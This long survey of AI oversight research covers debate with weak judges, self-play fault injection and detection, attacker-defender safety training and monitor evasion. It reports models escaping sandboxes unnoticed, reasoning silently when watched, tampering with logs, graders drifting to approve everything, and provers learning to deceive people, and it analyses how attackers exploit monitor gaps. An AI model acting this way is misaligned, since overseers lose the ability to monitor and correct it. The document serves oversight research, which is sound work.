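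Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Wells and colleagues used a model that had already largely mastered the easier problems and restricted how long it could reason. Still, a solver can improve while the judge becomes less reliable, which is acceptable only if the developers don't plan to use the verdicts as oversight data.

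### When a critic helps the judge

Developers could also use debate without training the debaters, to get more accurate verdicts from a judge they already have. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A solver proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. The judge then labelled the answer right or wrong. For comparison, the judge also read cases in which the solver defended its answer without a critic.

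The table gives the change in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
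| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, within noise | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, within noise | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. This is useful in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the solver to repeat its mistake. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also did less of its own checking when a critic was present, and often just summarised what the critic said.

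A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit. Verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed in 94% to 99% of cases, so a developer who only needs labels can omit rebuttals. This is consistent with the DeepMind result, in which rebuttals helped a weakened judge while the critic was learning to exploit it, because the critics here had no such training.

Five pairings are too few to establish why debate helps some judges and not others. In May, Elasky and colleagues emphasised the critic's advantage over the judge. In June, after adding mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal wrote in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps when the judge has a minimum level of ability. If the critic's advantage explains the benefit, debate should remain useful as debaters improve, but if judges need a minimum ability and harder tasks raise it, developers will have to keep improving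 their judges too. Elasky and colleagues also cite a scaling study in which debate did best of four oversight games but became less successful as the overseen model grew stronger.

### People and models as judges

If models judge debates as well as people do, developers could train with almost no human verdicts. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 507 people and more than 75,000 decisions by models.

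The experiment covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each topic had ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose the statement they thought was true before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

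In the main human group, which heard both sides, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single model that argued for one assigned statement, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Hearing both sides therefore seems to help people correct a mistaken belief.

But 57.6% is a poor score on questions with two possible answers. The percentages imply that the group had 92 people, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing or than the comparison group's accuracy. Part of the improvement may come from the group's unusually low starting point.

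The same statements were much easier for most of the model judges, which in this part of the study had no assigned beliefs:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% (significant rise) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% (significant rise) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
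| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant fall) |

The paper's title is true of most of these models, but it could mislead readers about which judges to use. Every model except the tiny Gemma was more accurate than people, even when debate lowered its accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debates added little. Developers most want to use debate in cases where the judge wouldn't already know the answer.

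To imitate such cases, the researchers instructed model judges to start from a true or false belief. Among judges given a false belief, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. These results are hard to interpret, because a judge that keeps a false belief may just be following instructions rather than be unable to revise it. They do show that two capable models can react to the same debates in opposite ways.

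Groups of human and model judges also differed. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts, weighting them by confidence, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%. Increasing the number of model judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. In groups of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Mixing different models reversed this pattern. Copies of a model tend to share mistakes, so adding more of them is a poor substitute for several independent people.

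I think the study supports replacing human judges only where developers have already tested the model judge on similar debates with known answers. It doesn't show that people would be safe judges either, because its debaters weren't trained to win debates. DeepMind's critic quickly learned to exploit its judge's weaknesses through such training. People have weaknesses too, and training a critic on human verdicts would reward it for finding them.

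### The human data that debate saves

Debate avoids the most expensive kind of label, an expert's verdict on a whole piece of work. DeepMind's solver improved during debate training without any of these labels, and the critic didn't need human-written critiques like those OpenAI collected for CriticGPT. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, people would instead design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong.

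None of these experiments trained a monitor or an auditor, but debate could be a suitable way to train one. A monitor would take the solver's role and declare a transcript honest, and a critic would try to prove it wrong by pointing to a command. The critic would do the reading needed to confirm that a transcript is clean, and the judge would look only at the disputed command. Sabotage spread over many defensible decisions would still be hard to catch, because neither side could reduce it to one simple fact.

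Such a system would still need three kinds of human data. The judge has to learn what counts as misbehaviour, including each company's own rules. People have to judge a sample of debates, either to train the model judge or to check that it still agrees with them as the debaters change. Developers also need cases with known answers, because they can't tell from the judge's own scores whether a debater has fooled it.

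Those cases could be the hardest to get. A team would need about 7,000 independent cases with known answers for each method compared to have an 80% chance of confirming an improvement as small as DeepMind's at the usual 5% significance level. Such cases are easy to get in mathematics, but people reviewed only 2,690 transcripts for MALT. But roughly 350 cases per method would be enough to detect a ten-point drop in accuracy.

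## Self-play between models that create faults and models that find them

In debate training, models improve by competing, but a judge they can fool decides who wins. In board games, the rules decide. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and no human games, and became stronger than any person.

Self-play suits board games because the rules determine who won, so every game automatically gets a correct label. The opponent is also a copy of the learner, so it improves at the same pace and the games stay close. The learner gets the most information from close games because, by the formula used earlier for labels, the result of a game between equals carries one bit, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries only 0.08 bits.

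An overseer could learn in a similar way from an opponent that creates faults, because the faults would get harder to find as the overseer improved. But something has to determine the winner of each round as reliably as the rules of chess do.

| Task | What can settle the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a bug | Unit tests | Tests can't tell whether a bug is realistic |
| Spotting a security weakness in new code | A working exploit | It confirms only known kinds of weakness |
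| Spotting a false step in a mathematical solution | Whether a solver can still reach the known answer | It misses errors that the solver can recover from |
| Resisting harmful requests | A judge model | The judge makes mistakes |
| Spotting sabotage in a transcript | The saboteur's instructions | The sabotage may have failed or been trivial |

Tests and exploits come closest to the rules of a game because their results depend on what the code does when it runs, not on anyone's opinion of it.

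### One round of breaking and repairing code

At Meta, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model to play both sides:

1. The model gets a working software project and finds out how to run its tests.
2. As the injector, it breaks the code, then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage.
3. A program confirms that the original code passes the full tests, that the broken code fails some of them, and that every changed file contributes to the failure.
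4. As the solver, the same model gets the broken project and a description of the missing tests. It makes eight separate attempts at a repair.
5. A program restores the original tests and runs them on each attempt.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the model on the results of both roles.

The solver gets 1 point if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on $s$, the share of attempts that succeed:

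$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the bug is invalid}\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-1.8s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts earns the injector 0.78 points, and one that it repairs seven times costs 0.58. The injector therefore benefits from hard bugs, but if it makes them too hard, all eight attempts will probably fail. For a valid bug that the solver repairs with probability $p$, the injector's average reward is

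$$1-1.8p-1.8(1-p)^8$$

The average reward is highest, at 0.37, when $p$ is about 26%. If the solver improves until it repairs the same bug 75% of the time, the average reward falls to −0.35, and the injector has to create a harder one. Failed repairs also become new bugs for the solver, and these resemble the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something.

After this training, the share of tasks the model solved rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model also consistently scored higher than a copy trained on the same projects with bug reports and tests that people had written or curated. This is strong evidence that self-play can replace human-written tasks in a field with good automatic checks.

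The difficulty formula seems to contribute little, though. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the injector for any valid bug, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a single noisy success rate gives the injector too little information about what makes a bug hard. Training only on bugs saved from earlier rounds was clearly worse, so it may matter more that a changing model keeps producing new bugs.

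The injector's instructions also mattered. When simply asked for bugs, it made trivial one-line changes. It did best when it could also undo past improvements recorded in the project's history, so the method still drew on human work.

This loop trains a repairer more than an overseer. The solver is told that the code is broken and which tests it has to pass, whereas a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong.

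### Training the model that looks for faults

An earlier method trained the checker directly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong ones that fooled it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful prover's work but less accurate on the sneaky prover's, so the game also trained a model to be better at deceiving people.

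The original game also made solutions less accurate, because one model had to make its work both correct and easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions so that they are easy to check. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) trains the solver instead. The solver receives comments from either a helpful critic that points out real errors or a misleading one that makes errors up, and has to work out which critic it has.

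In *SPC* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues train a critic to judge single steps of a solution. A sneaky generator turns a correct step into a wrong one, and another model then tries several times to finish the solution from each version. The researchers use the pair of steps only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. If the critic spots the altered step, it gains a point and the generator loses one. Otherwise, the generator gains a point and the critic loses one.

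The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test in which people marked the errors, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. But both models first learned their roles from the human marks in PRM800K, and the critic's initial training alone used about 21,800 critiques that agreed with those marks. Self-play built on a large human dataset, and monitors have no comparable dataset to start from.

The closest match to an overseer's job is *Peer Pressure*, from Amazon (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which trained attackers to write code changes that complete a real development task while hiding a known kind of security weakness. Attackers get no reward for such a change unless it works, passes the tests and lets a real exploit succeed. They also write harmless changes and are rewarded when a reviewer wrongly flags one, so the reviewers practice avoiding false alarms.

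On four unfamiliar applications, a reviewer with 7 billion parameters reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on vulnerable changes and on harmless ones, so guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.8, without this training, scored 60.4%, and a copy of the small reviewer trained on fixed security examples scored 59.3%. A separate agent that searched whole projects fully traced 23 of 172 published vulnerabilities, up from 7 before training.

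Self-play therefore made a small overseer better than a much larger general model, but still too unreliable to depend on. If it were equally accurate on both kinds of change, it would flag about 35% of the harmless ones. The "harmless" label means only that the exploit failed, so a reviewer that found some other weakness would be marked wrong.

### Attackers and defenders

Developers use the same kind of game to train models to resist manipulation. The defender in these games is usually the model being overseen, not the overseer, but the results show how much it helps to train against an opponent that also learns.

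*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and a separate judge model decides whether the answer is harmful. Half the requests are harmless, and the defender loses if it refuses them, which discourages it from refusing everything. On one test of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B originally gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time. Training against fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, while self-play reduced it to 37.2%. Self-play helped much less against an outside system that plans attacks over several messages, lowering the attacker's success rate from 76% to 66%.

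OpenAI has used self-play on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It plays against defenders that have to resist the attacks and still finish their original tasks. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the attacker's output. In a test outside the training data, fewer than 4% of the attacker's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. On the strongest attacks and on whole types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time.

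In December 2026, Merkelbach and Hobbhahn reported in *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade* that a monitor trained against an attacker model became harder to deceive, including by attackers that were not used in its training.

### Opponents that repeat themselves

An attacker trained against a fixed defender can keep succeeding with one trick. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker this way, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. However, training against an opponent that also learns isn't always enough to keep attacks varied. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and Pahwa and colleagues report that a single attacker and reviewer get stuck on one strategy, after which neither learns much. Both teams used several opponents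 at once.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, measure this narrowing. They sort attacks into 120 kinds and calculate

$$\frac{H(\mathbf p)}{\log 120}$$

where $H(\mathbf p)$ is the entropy of the attacker's choices. The result is 1 if the attacker uses every kind equally often, and 0.29 if it uses only four. A narrow attacker also makes the defender forget, because the defender stops practising against older attacks and becomes vulnerable to them again. Yu and colleagues build on *MAGIC* (2026), in which each side learns while the other stays frozen. They add a reward for attacks of neglected kinds, and they keep an archive of successful attacks to use again in the defender's training.

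### Collusion and one-sided games

Copies of one model can both score well without doing the task. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies a model that writes answers and also grades them. Training can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the grader more lenient, and leniency is often easier. The grader drifted towards approving everything, and over 400 training steps the model lost about 19 points on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions.

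*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) removes this shared interest by making one side's gain the other's loss. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that attackers and defenders don't have exactly opposite aims, and instead trains two models that share no weights. But models with separate weights can still miss the same faults. Pahwa and colleagues warn that when the models writing and reviewing code come from the same family, the reviewer tends to miss exactly the weaknesses the writer introduces.

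Agents can collude without intending to cooperate. In *PROVE* (2026), one agent accepts or rejects another's work. If the work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it without evidence earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$. When 99% of work is honest, as in many monitoring jobs, approving everything earns an average of 9.9 points out of 10. *PROVE* therefore ties the reward to verified evidence instead of the outcome alone.

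Self-play can also stop improving the models because one side falls behind. In *SPC*, the first sneaky generator was weaker than the critic, and training both for a round widened the gap. Chen and colleagues made the games more even by pairing the improved generator with the original critic. A weak opponent can be hard to detect from training scores, because a reviewer's reward keeps rising after the attacker stops improving. Pahwa and colleagues therefore measured progress against an outside attacker and earlier opponents.

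Wei and colleagues identify a deeper difference from chess. A chess program has to play well to keep winning, but an injector earns the most reward when the solver succeeds at a fixed rate. In theory, the injector could write a test that fails at random, so that no repair succeeds more than 26% of the time. It would then earn the maximum reward forever while the solver learned nothing. A subtler strategy would be to keep making one kind of problem longer. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should stop training well before the injector finds its best strategy, so AlphaZero's success with prolonged self-play doesn't carry over to this game.

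### Faults that no real system would produce

Tests can confirm that a bug breaks the code, but not that it resembles a mistake a person would make. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, found that ordinary self-play improved repairs early in training, then made them worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. The model that inserted bugs had drifted towards ones that were hard but unrealistic.

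They corrected this with 900 reference bugs, about half of which people had written or edited. The injector received extra reward when its changes resembled the reference bugs, and the solver trained directly on some of them. Either measure alone raised the average repair rate from 29.1% to at most 30.9%, but both together raised it to 36.1%. A few hundred human examples can therefore influence a much larger supply of synthetic ones.

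| Source of the bugs | Ordinary self-play | With mixed reference bugs | With only human-written or edited reference bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63.7% | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| People editing a model's code | 31.5% | 37.0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7% | 21.3% | 11.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 21.3% | 11.0% |

The test had only 127 tasks, so the gain from 63.7% to 65.0% amounts to one or two repairs. The large improvements were on models' mistakes, and they required examples of such mistakes. An overseer of AI agents would probably likewise need reference cases from real agents. Choi and colleagues saw benefits with as few as 50 reference bugs, so METR's 171 natural cases of misbehaviour may be useful despite being few. But none of those cases involves sandbagging, so they couldn't be used to keep invented examples of sandbagging realistic.

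### Where the new information comes from

In the code games, the new information comes from running the program, because two copies of a model can't discover a fact about it just by exchanging opinions. An exploit might work when both models expected it to fail, and the reviewer can then learn something that no person or model knew. Self-play also concentrates these runs on cases the reviewer gets wrong.

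When a model judges the results, self-play can only teach what that judge can detect. Liu and colleagues prove that if neither side can improve its strategy any further, the defender's answers to every attack will be safe by the judge's standard. If the judge overlooks a kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for exposing it and the defender gets no penalty for causing it. More rounds won't correct the mistake and may make the defender rely on it.

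The gains in the experiment also appeared on tests scored by other judges, so they weren't just an effect of one judge's errors. Training with a newer judge model improved eight of 11 safety measures, so better judgement had to come from outside the self-play game.

Research sabotage falls between these cases. A saboteur model could record what it changed, and a program could rerun the experiment with and without the change to see whether the conclusion differs. This would give new information about each change's effect, much as *SPC* tests whether an altered step ruins a solution. But honest choices can change a conclusion too, so someone would still have to judge which changes were legitimate.

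## Whether attackers have better data than overseers

Self-play gives both sides equal practice, but outside it, a model that misbehaves and the overseer watching it may have learned from very different material. Four arguments suggest that this data asymmetry favours the attacker, meaning any model or person doing something the overseer is supposed to catch:

- More public material teaches attack than detection.
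- An attacker learns when it succeeds, while an overseer never sees what it missed.
- Each new model makes old oversight data stale.
- The overseer must cover every case, while the attacker needs only one gap.

If these arguments are right, attackers would always have more data to learn from, so overseers could fall behind even if developers use every method described so far.

### Public records of attack and defence

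Cybersecurity allows a measured comparison, because attackers and defenders have both kept records for decades.

Public databases list known software vulnerabilities, and people who enter hacking contests often publish accounts of how they solved each puzzle. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), these write-ups include the tools, the dead ends and the final steps, and developers now train hacking agents on them. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues collected 6,188 good write-ups from 543 contests.

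Few of the contest systems still run, so Zhuo and colleagues had two models re-enact the solutions. One played the contestant. The other played the computer, using the write-up as a guide, and could give small hints. After training on 9,464 re-enactments, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B solved 33.4% of the puzzles in three benchmarks, up from 22.0%. Models can therefore gain skill from public accounts of attacks without access to the original systems.

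On the defending side, the closest human equivalent of an overseen AI agent is an employee who misuses legitimate access to a company's systems. Security researchers call this an insider threat and train detectors on logs of logins, emails and file use. Companies rarely release such logs, so most public datasets are artificial. CERT is still the standard one, according to *OrgForge-IT* (2026). *Insight-LLM* (2025) gives the sizes of two CERT versions. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives, including its own dataset, which was generated by AI agents playing the employees of a small organisation.

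| Dataset | Size | Attacks | How it was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT r4.2 | 32.8 million activities | 7,316 activities by 70 of 1,000 employees | Simulated, with attacks added by experts |
| CERT r5.2 | 79.9 million activities | 10,306 activities by 99 of 2,000 employees | Simulated in the same way |
| TWOS | Five days of activity | Staged in a contest | Six teams of students |
| ChimeraLog | 25 billion log entries | 5 billion entries, from 15 kinds of attack | Simulated by AI agents in a 20-person organisation |

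The number of attackers is more informative than the number of activities. A detector trained on the smaller version of CERT learns from only 70 attackers, none of them real, compared with METR's 171 natural cases of AI misbehaviour.

Existing detectors reach an average F1 of 0.99 on CERT but only 0.83 on ChimeraLog. Even 0.83 may overstate how well they would work in practice, because a fifth of ChimeraLog's entries come from attacks, compared with about one activity in 4,500 in CERT r4.2. If a detector with 83% precision and an 83% catch rate on ChimeraLog kept the same miss and false alarm rates when attacks were as rare as in CERT, only about one in 230 of its flags would point to an actual attack.

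Most real defensive data are private. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey of AI tools for the teams that monitor company networks, describes the available datasets as often small, biased and full of duplicates. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) adds that rules on where data may be stored prevent anyone from building one representative global dataset.

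More public material seems to teach attack than detection, but the attack material has gaps too. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) says that records of complex attacks on real systems are hard to get, partly because releasing them raises ethical problems. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that the internet shows which attack worked but rarely the 15 that failed before it. Finished audit reports also rarely include the failed attempts.

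Anyone with a description of an attack can run it on a test system and record what it leaves in the logs, which gives defenders a labelled example. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* trained both an attack model and a defence model on generated data of this kind, which paired attacks with information for detecting them. Defenders also need records of harmless activity to avoid false alarms. Security researchers outside AI companies can't easily get these records, but the companies have plenty from their own agents.

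The same holds for the flaws that AI systems discover. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) finds that the AI skills useful for attack overlap heavily with those useful for defence. A system that tests a network for flaws can help the network's owner fix them or help an intruder exploit them. But the intruder can use a flaw immediately, while the owner benefits only once someone has written, tested and installed a repair. AI has found flaws faster than they have been repaired, so a discovery equally useful to both sides can still favour the attacker for months.

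When AI agents attack and defend at the same time, the attackers don't clearly win. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on 15-minute contests of this kind against live opponents. Even when a defence counted only if the service stayed available, there was no significant difference between the defenders' success rate and the attackers' rate of getting in. That doesn't prove the sides were equal, and a longer contest might have helped the attackers, who often ran out of time to finish attacks with several stages.

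Attackers' advantage in public material probably matters most when an AI agent breaks into computer systems, because thousands of write-ups explain how. There is probably no comparable collection of worked examples on quietly biasing a machine learning experiment, so an agent that sabotages research would have little more to learn from than its overseer does.

### Who finds out what worked

Overseers learn a lot about their false alarms, because people check what they flag. Missed attacks are harder to find. If a monitor passes a transcript that contains an attack and nobody reads it, the transcript stays in the records as harmless, and a later monitor may train on it with the wrong label.

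UK AISI dealt with this problem when it measured cheating in its own tests. Its staff estimated their monitor's miss rate on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and they treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Such an estimate covers only cheating that people can find. Suppose they can find only half of all cheating, and the monitor misses 10% of that half and 80% of the rest. The estimated miss rate would be 10%, but the true rate would be 45%.

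But a misbehaving model usually gets even less feedback. It may not see the monitor's verdict, and today's models generally don't change their weights between sessions, so a success in one session doesn't improve its attempts in the next. *Whetstones* (2026) makes a similar argument about malware that adapts to the defences against it. The defender can train on stored records repeatedly, while the malware has to try things on live systems, one at a time, and risks exposure with each attempt. A defender can also build a decoy that rewards the wrong behaviour, which the attacker then learns.

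The risk of being caught rises quickly with repeated attempts. If a monitor misses 20% of attempts and its misses are independent, a model that makes three attempts has a 99.2% chance of being caught at least once. The model would need hundreds of attempts to find out which of two approaches worked slightly better.

Developers can replay a session from any point, change one detail and see what the model does differently. They can also read the model's internal activity, and after an incident they or outside evaluators can review the transcripts, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. Developers may still fail to find what they missed, but attackers have no equivalent methods.

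The reply is weaker during training, when a model gets a reward for every attempt. If that reward depends on a monitor's verdict, the model gets plentiful feedback on the monitor. Models may also adapt without any feedback, which weakens the reply too. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

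### Data that goes out of date

CERT also shows how oversight data becomes outdated. Its simulated employees worked from January 2010 to June 2011, and *OrgForge-IT* notes that its logs contain no chat threads or project tickets, though modern companies produce many of both. Detectors trained on old logs can fail simply because ordinary work has changed. Every existing method Yu and colleagues tested did significantly worse when the data changed, although training on ChimeraLog helped the methods handle the change better.

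AI models change faster than offices do. UK AISI has been tracking the effect on monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to argue that current oversight rests on foundations likely to erode. By December, AISI's tests of new models showed that some of this erosion was happening faster than Taylor and colleagues had anticipated.

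One set of tests used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

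AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model whose developer AISI didn't name. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape.

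These results are strong evidence that *test* results become outdated. A developer who had tested the monitor only on earlier models would have expected an undetected escape rate of less than 15%, a third of the rate for Mythos 5.2.

These results are weaker evidence about old *training* data. A monitor can learn from new examples if new models misbehave in new ways, but more examples may not help if those models leave less evidence of what they did. A model that works through a 40-minute problem without writing anything leaves out the written reasoning that monitors used to read, and labels can't restore it.

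New labels are also harder to collect when agents write down less of their reasoning, because word searches like METR's find fewer cases.

The trend will probably continue, because ordinary progress is one of its causes. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models better at predicting text before further training can also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

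Developers can respond by testing each new model before release and collecting fresh examples from it. They can generate staged transcripts and hidden behaviours without waiting for people to label years of real use. The main difficulty is that the model may recognise the tests. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't mean that it behaved differently, but if a model does behave differently in tests, the new examples won't match the behaviour a monitor has to check in real use.

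Much of the older data should stay useful too, because editing a test file to pass a test is cheating whichever model does it. In AISI's sandbox tests, the monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI concludes that monitoring still works where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken monitoring of the company's internal work, but their written reasoning stayed transparent while they did it. METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

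### One gap or every case

The claim that an overseer must cover every case while an attacker needs only one gap sounds like simple arithmetic. Write $m$ for the miss rate and suppose an attacker makes $n$ independent attempts. The chance that at least one goes unnoticed is

$$1-(1-m)^n$$

If an overseer misses 20% of attacks, an attacker that makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one past it. But the attacker is also almost certain to get caught at least once. If the first detection ends the attempts and one success is enough, the attacker succeeds only when its first attempt goes unnoticed, so its chance is 20% however many attempts it planned. Its chance is 89% only if nobody acts on detections, so most of its apparent advantage in this example comes from a failure to respond.

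Some kinds of harm also take several steps, and the attacker has to avoid notice at each one. If each of five steps has a 40% chance of raising an alarm, the sequence goes unnoticed only 8% of the time. This may be one reason AISI's monitor did well on complicated escapes, though longer sequences also give a model more chances to make a mistake.

The argument is strongest when a monitor's misses aren't independent. If its training data left out a kind of misbehaviour, the monitor may miss every instance of it. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, for example, a small monitor trained on unsafe code missed 90% of the code that gamed its tests. An attacker that repeated such an attack would face little risk of being caught.

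To exploit a gap in a monitor's coverage, a model would first have to know where the gap was. If the monitor covered 19 of 20 kinds of attack and the model chose one at random, it would find the gap 5% of the time, and otherwise the monitor would probably catch it. A single model with little feedback is therefore unlikely to find a narrow gap deliberately.

Ordinary misbehaviour doesn't depend on anyone looking for a gap, though. Across tens of millions of transcripts, as at OpenAI, an agent that knows nothing about the monitor will sooner or later take a shortcut no one anticipated. Developers need varied data to catch these cases even if no model ever schemes against them.

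### Oversight as a game with ratings

An attacker may also win because it is more capable than the overseer, whatever data either side has. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by treating oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They gave each model an Elo rating in both roles, as chess players have. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

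$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. A Guard rated 100 points lower wins 36% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues compared each model's rating in an oversight game with its general rating, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They assume that a model's game rating stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line with its general rating, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. The slope of the rising part shows how much general progress helps a Guard or a Houdini.

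The researchers also considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Suppose the final Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's, but their ratings in the game are equal, and each general point adds one game point in either role. If the Guard oversees the final Houdini directly, it wins 50% of the time. If an intermediate model splits the gap in half, the Guard at each step has a 200-point advantage in the game and wins 76% of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the chain works 58% of the time.

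When the Houdini has the advantage over an overseer of equal general ability, extra steps can make oversight less likely to succeed because each one adds another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues therefore chose the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The Guard's task | As general ability rises | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
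| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

Debate's result looks much better than it is, because a judge who guesses would be right 50% of the time, while a random player in the other games almost never wins.

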